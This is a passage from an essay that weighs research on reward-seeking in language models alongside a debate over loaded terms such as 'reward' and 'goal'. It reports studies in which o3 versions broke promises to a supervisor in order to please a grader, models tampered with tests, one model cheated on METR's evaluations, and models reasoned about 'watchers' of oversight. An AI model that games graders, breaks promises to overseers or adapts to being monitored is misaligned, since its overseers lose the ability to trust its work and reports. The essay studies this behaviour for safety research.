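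In 2025, Turner withdrew one part of the argument, the assumption that networks would acquire other motives before they had any concept of reward. Language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner now thinks it more likely that models will aim at reward, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a model that reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can't do both.

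Turner distinguishes this from specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test results into a program instead of solving the problem. People call both "reward hacking". Frontier models often game specifications, but a model could do so out of habit, without considering its reward.

Separating the two requires changing what a model believes about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by training models on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewarded one style of code while users preferred another, and a second copy on documents in which the two styles were swapped. The documents included users' preferences because a model that learned only what the grader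 rewards might assume that users wanted the same thing. The researchers call a model reward-seeking if the two copies write different code, each following what it believes the grader rewards.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and before any safety training. As training progressed, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their responses to conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task.

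| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The researchers also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to tamper with tests while another group trained it on coding tasks. The average effect of its beliefs about the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, similar training raised the effect from 2 points to 15.

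This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes the grader rewards. It doesn't refute Turner's prediction, because the method doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. The rising trend also comes from a single training run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks.

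Reading the models' reasoning does not settle what they value either. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) found that o3 reasoned more about rewards and monitoring as its reinforcement learning went on. The model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and it increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight that the task had not mentioned. McDermott's problem arises here too, because a model that writes "reward" may just mean doing well, may be copying how people write about AI, or may be trying to get reward.

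People also disagree about how far this behaviour extends to ordinary use. The 2026 post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* distinguishes trained reflexes from a pursuit of reward that adapts when the situation changes. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much in METR's tests that METR could not give it a meaningful score, yet the post's author used it almost daily and could not recall it cheating. A researcher behind the OpenAI and Apollo studies replied that many people do see models cheat in everyday coding, and that nobody claims they do so all the time. The post's author agreed that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and said the post's main claim was that this depends on context. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs.

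### Replies to the attack on names

Several people who commented on Turner's essay agreed that the terms are suggestive but thought this was less of a problem than Turner claimed. One said that the terms aren't that bad for people who have worked with them enough to think about the actual training process. Another noted that mathematicians use "expectation" to mean a probability-weighted average, not a conscious being's anticipation. This commenter suggested criticizing arguments instead of words. If a term has led someone to a false conclusion, a critic should be able to replace the term with a literal description and show which step of the argument fails.

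The commenters tried McDermott's test on an argument by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that training could lead to a catastrophe. One said that "reward" could be replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" and the argument would still stand. Turner disagreed, arguing that without the word it is harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals that the system might pursue. The test is most useful in cases like this, where it turns a complaint about vocabulary into a dispute about one step in an argument.

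One commenter warned that literal descriptions can also make people feel they understand something when they don't. For example, replacing "agent" with "network trained by reinforcement learning" is precise, but it doesn't explain what agency is. Another commenter preferred to ask for a typical example whenever someone says "optimizer", and then check the argument against that example.

A neutral description can also leave out the risk. An accurate account of the promise experiment could say that the model called a file-editing tool, without mentioning that it had promised not to or that its choice depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. "Reward-seeking" is a loaded term, but it states a hypothesis, and Højmark and colleagues tested it in a way that could have produced evidence against it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a less loaded term, "verbalized metagaming",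 which means only that a model's written reasoning considers how its work will be graded or rewarded.

### Renaming "goal misgeneralization"

Under McDermott's test, "goal misgeneralization" becomes "G1073 misgeneralization". Researchers can still check everything in Shah and colleagues' definition, because it refers only to what a model does and what it could do with a little tuning.

It no longer seems to follow that the CoinRun agent wants to be at the end of the level, would look for another way there if someone blocked its path, or would resist retraining. Each of these claims needs separate evidence. The evidence on the first is mixed, because the network's critic and policy pointed to different goals.

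The word "goal" adds more to a description of the CoinRun agent than to one of Gopher, whose needless questions look more like a habit. McDermott's test requires anyone who says that a system has a goal to argue for that claim, but it doesn't show that either system lacks one.

### Have researchers drawn the wrong conclusions?

Even if the word "reward" invites a mistake, researchers may not make it. Turner's evidence that they have comes partly from conversations. Turner says that people who used the suspect words also made matching mistakes in reasoning when questioned, so the judgement did not rest on vocabulary alone. But Turner already suspected these people of confusion and was the only judge of their answers.

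Researchers' own admissions of confusion are more convincing. Even after writing a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, Turner believed that trained agents try to maximize reward, and estimates that such "word games" wasted about 3,000 hours of work. A commenter called mesaoptimizer admitted to confusing loose concepts such as "optimization pressure" with the actual training process dozens of times, and no longer endorses the term "mesa-optimizer" as a way of thinking about the problem, but still thinks that vague terms can hold valuable information. Turner later nearly made another mistake of this kind, in a draft post conceding that models' "reward hacking" had partly refuted the 2022 argument. Turner then remembered that the argument had not been about specification gaming.

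The evidence about published work is more disputed. Turner criticized the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization for calling reward an "objective". One of its co-authors replied that the team had fully understood that reward reinforces what a network already computes, and that the paper's account of deception would make no sense otherwise. The co-author also said that many readers had missed this, which would mean the word misled some of them.

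All of this evidence is testimony, mostly from people who chose to join the argument. A better test would be to describe the same training set-up to two groups of researchers, using "reward" for one and "reinforcement" for the other, and compare how the groups expect the network to behave in a new situation.

Turner also makes the much stronger claim that much of the case for AI accident risk amounts to word games. Evidence that individuals were confused does little to support this claim. As one commenter pointed out, a field's success depends more on its best work than its average work, so a critic would have to show that the strongest arguments fail when restated in literal terms. In the discussion of Cotra's argument, the two sides disagreed about whether that argument fails when restated this way.
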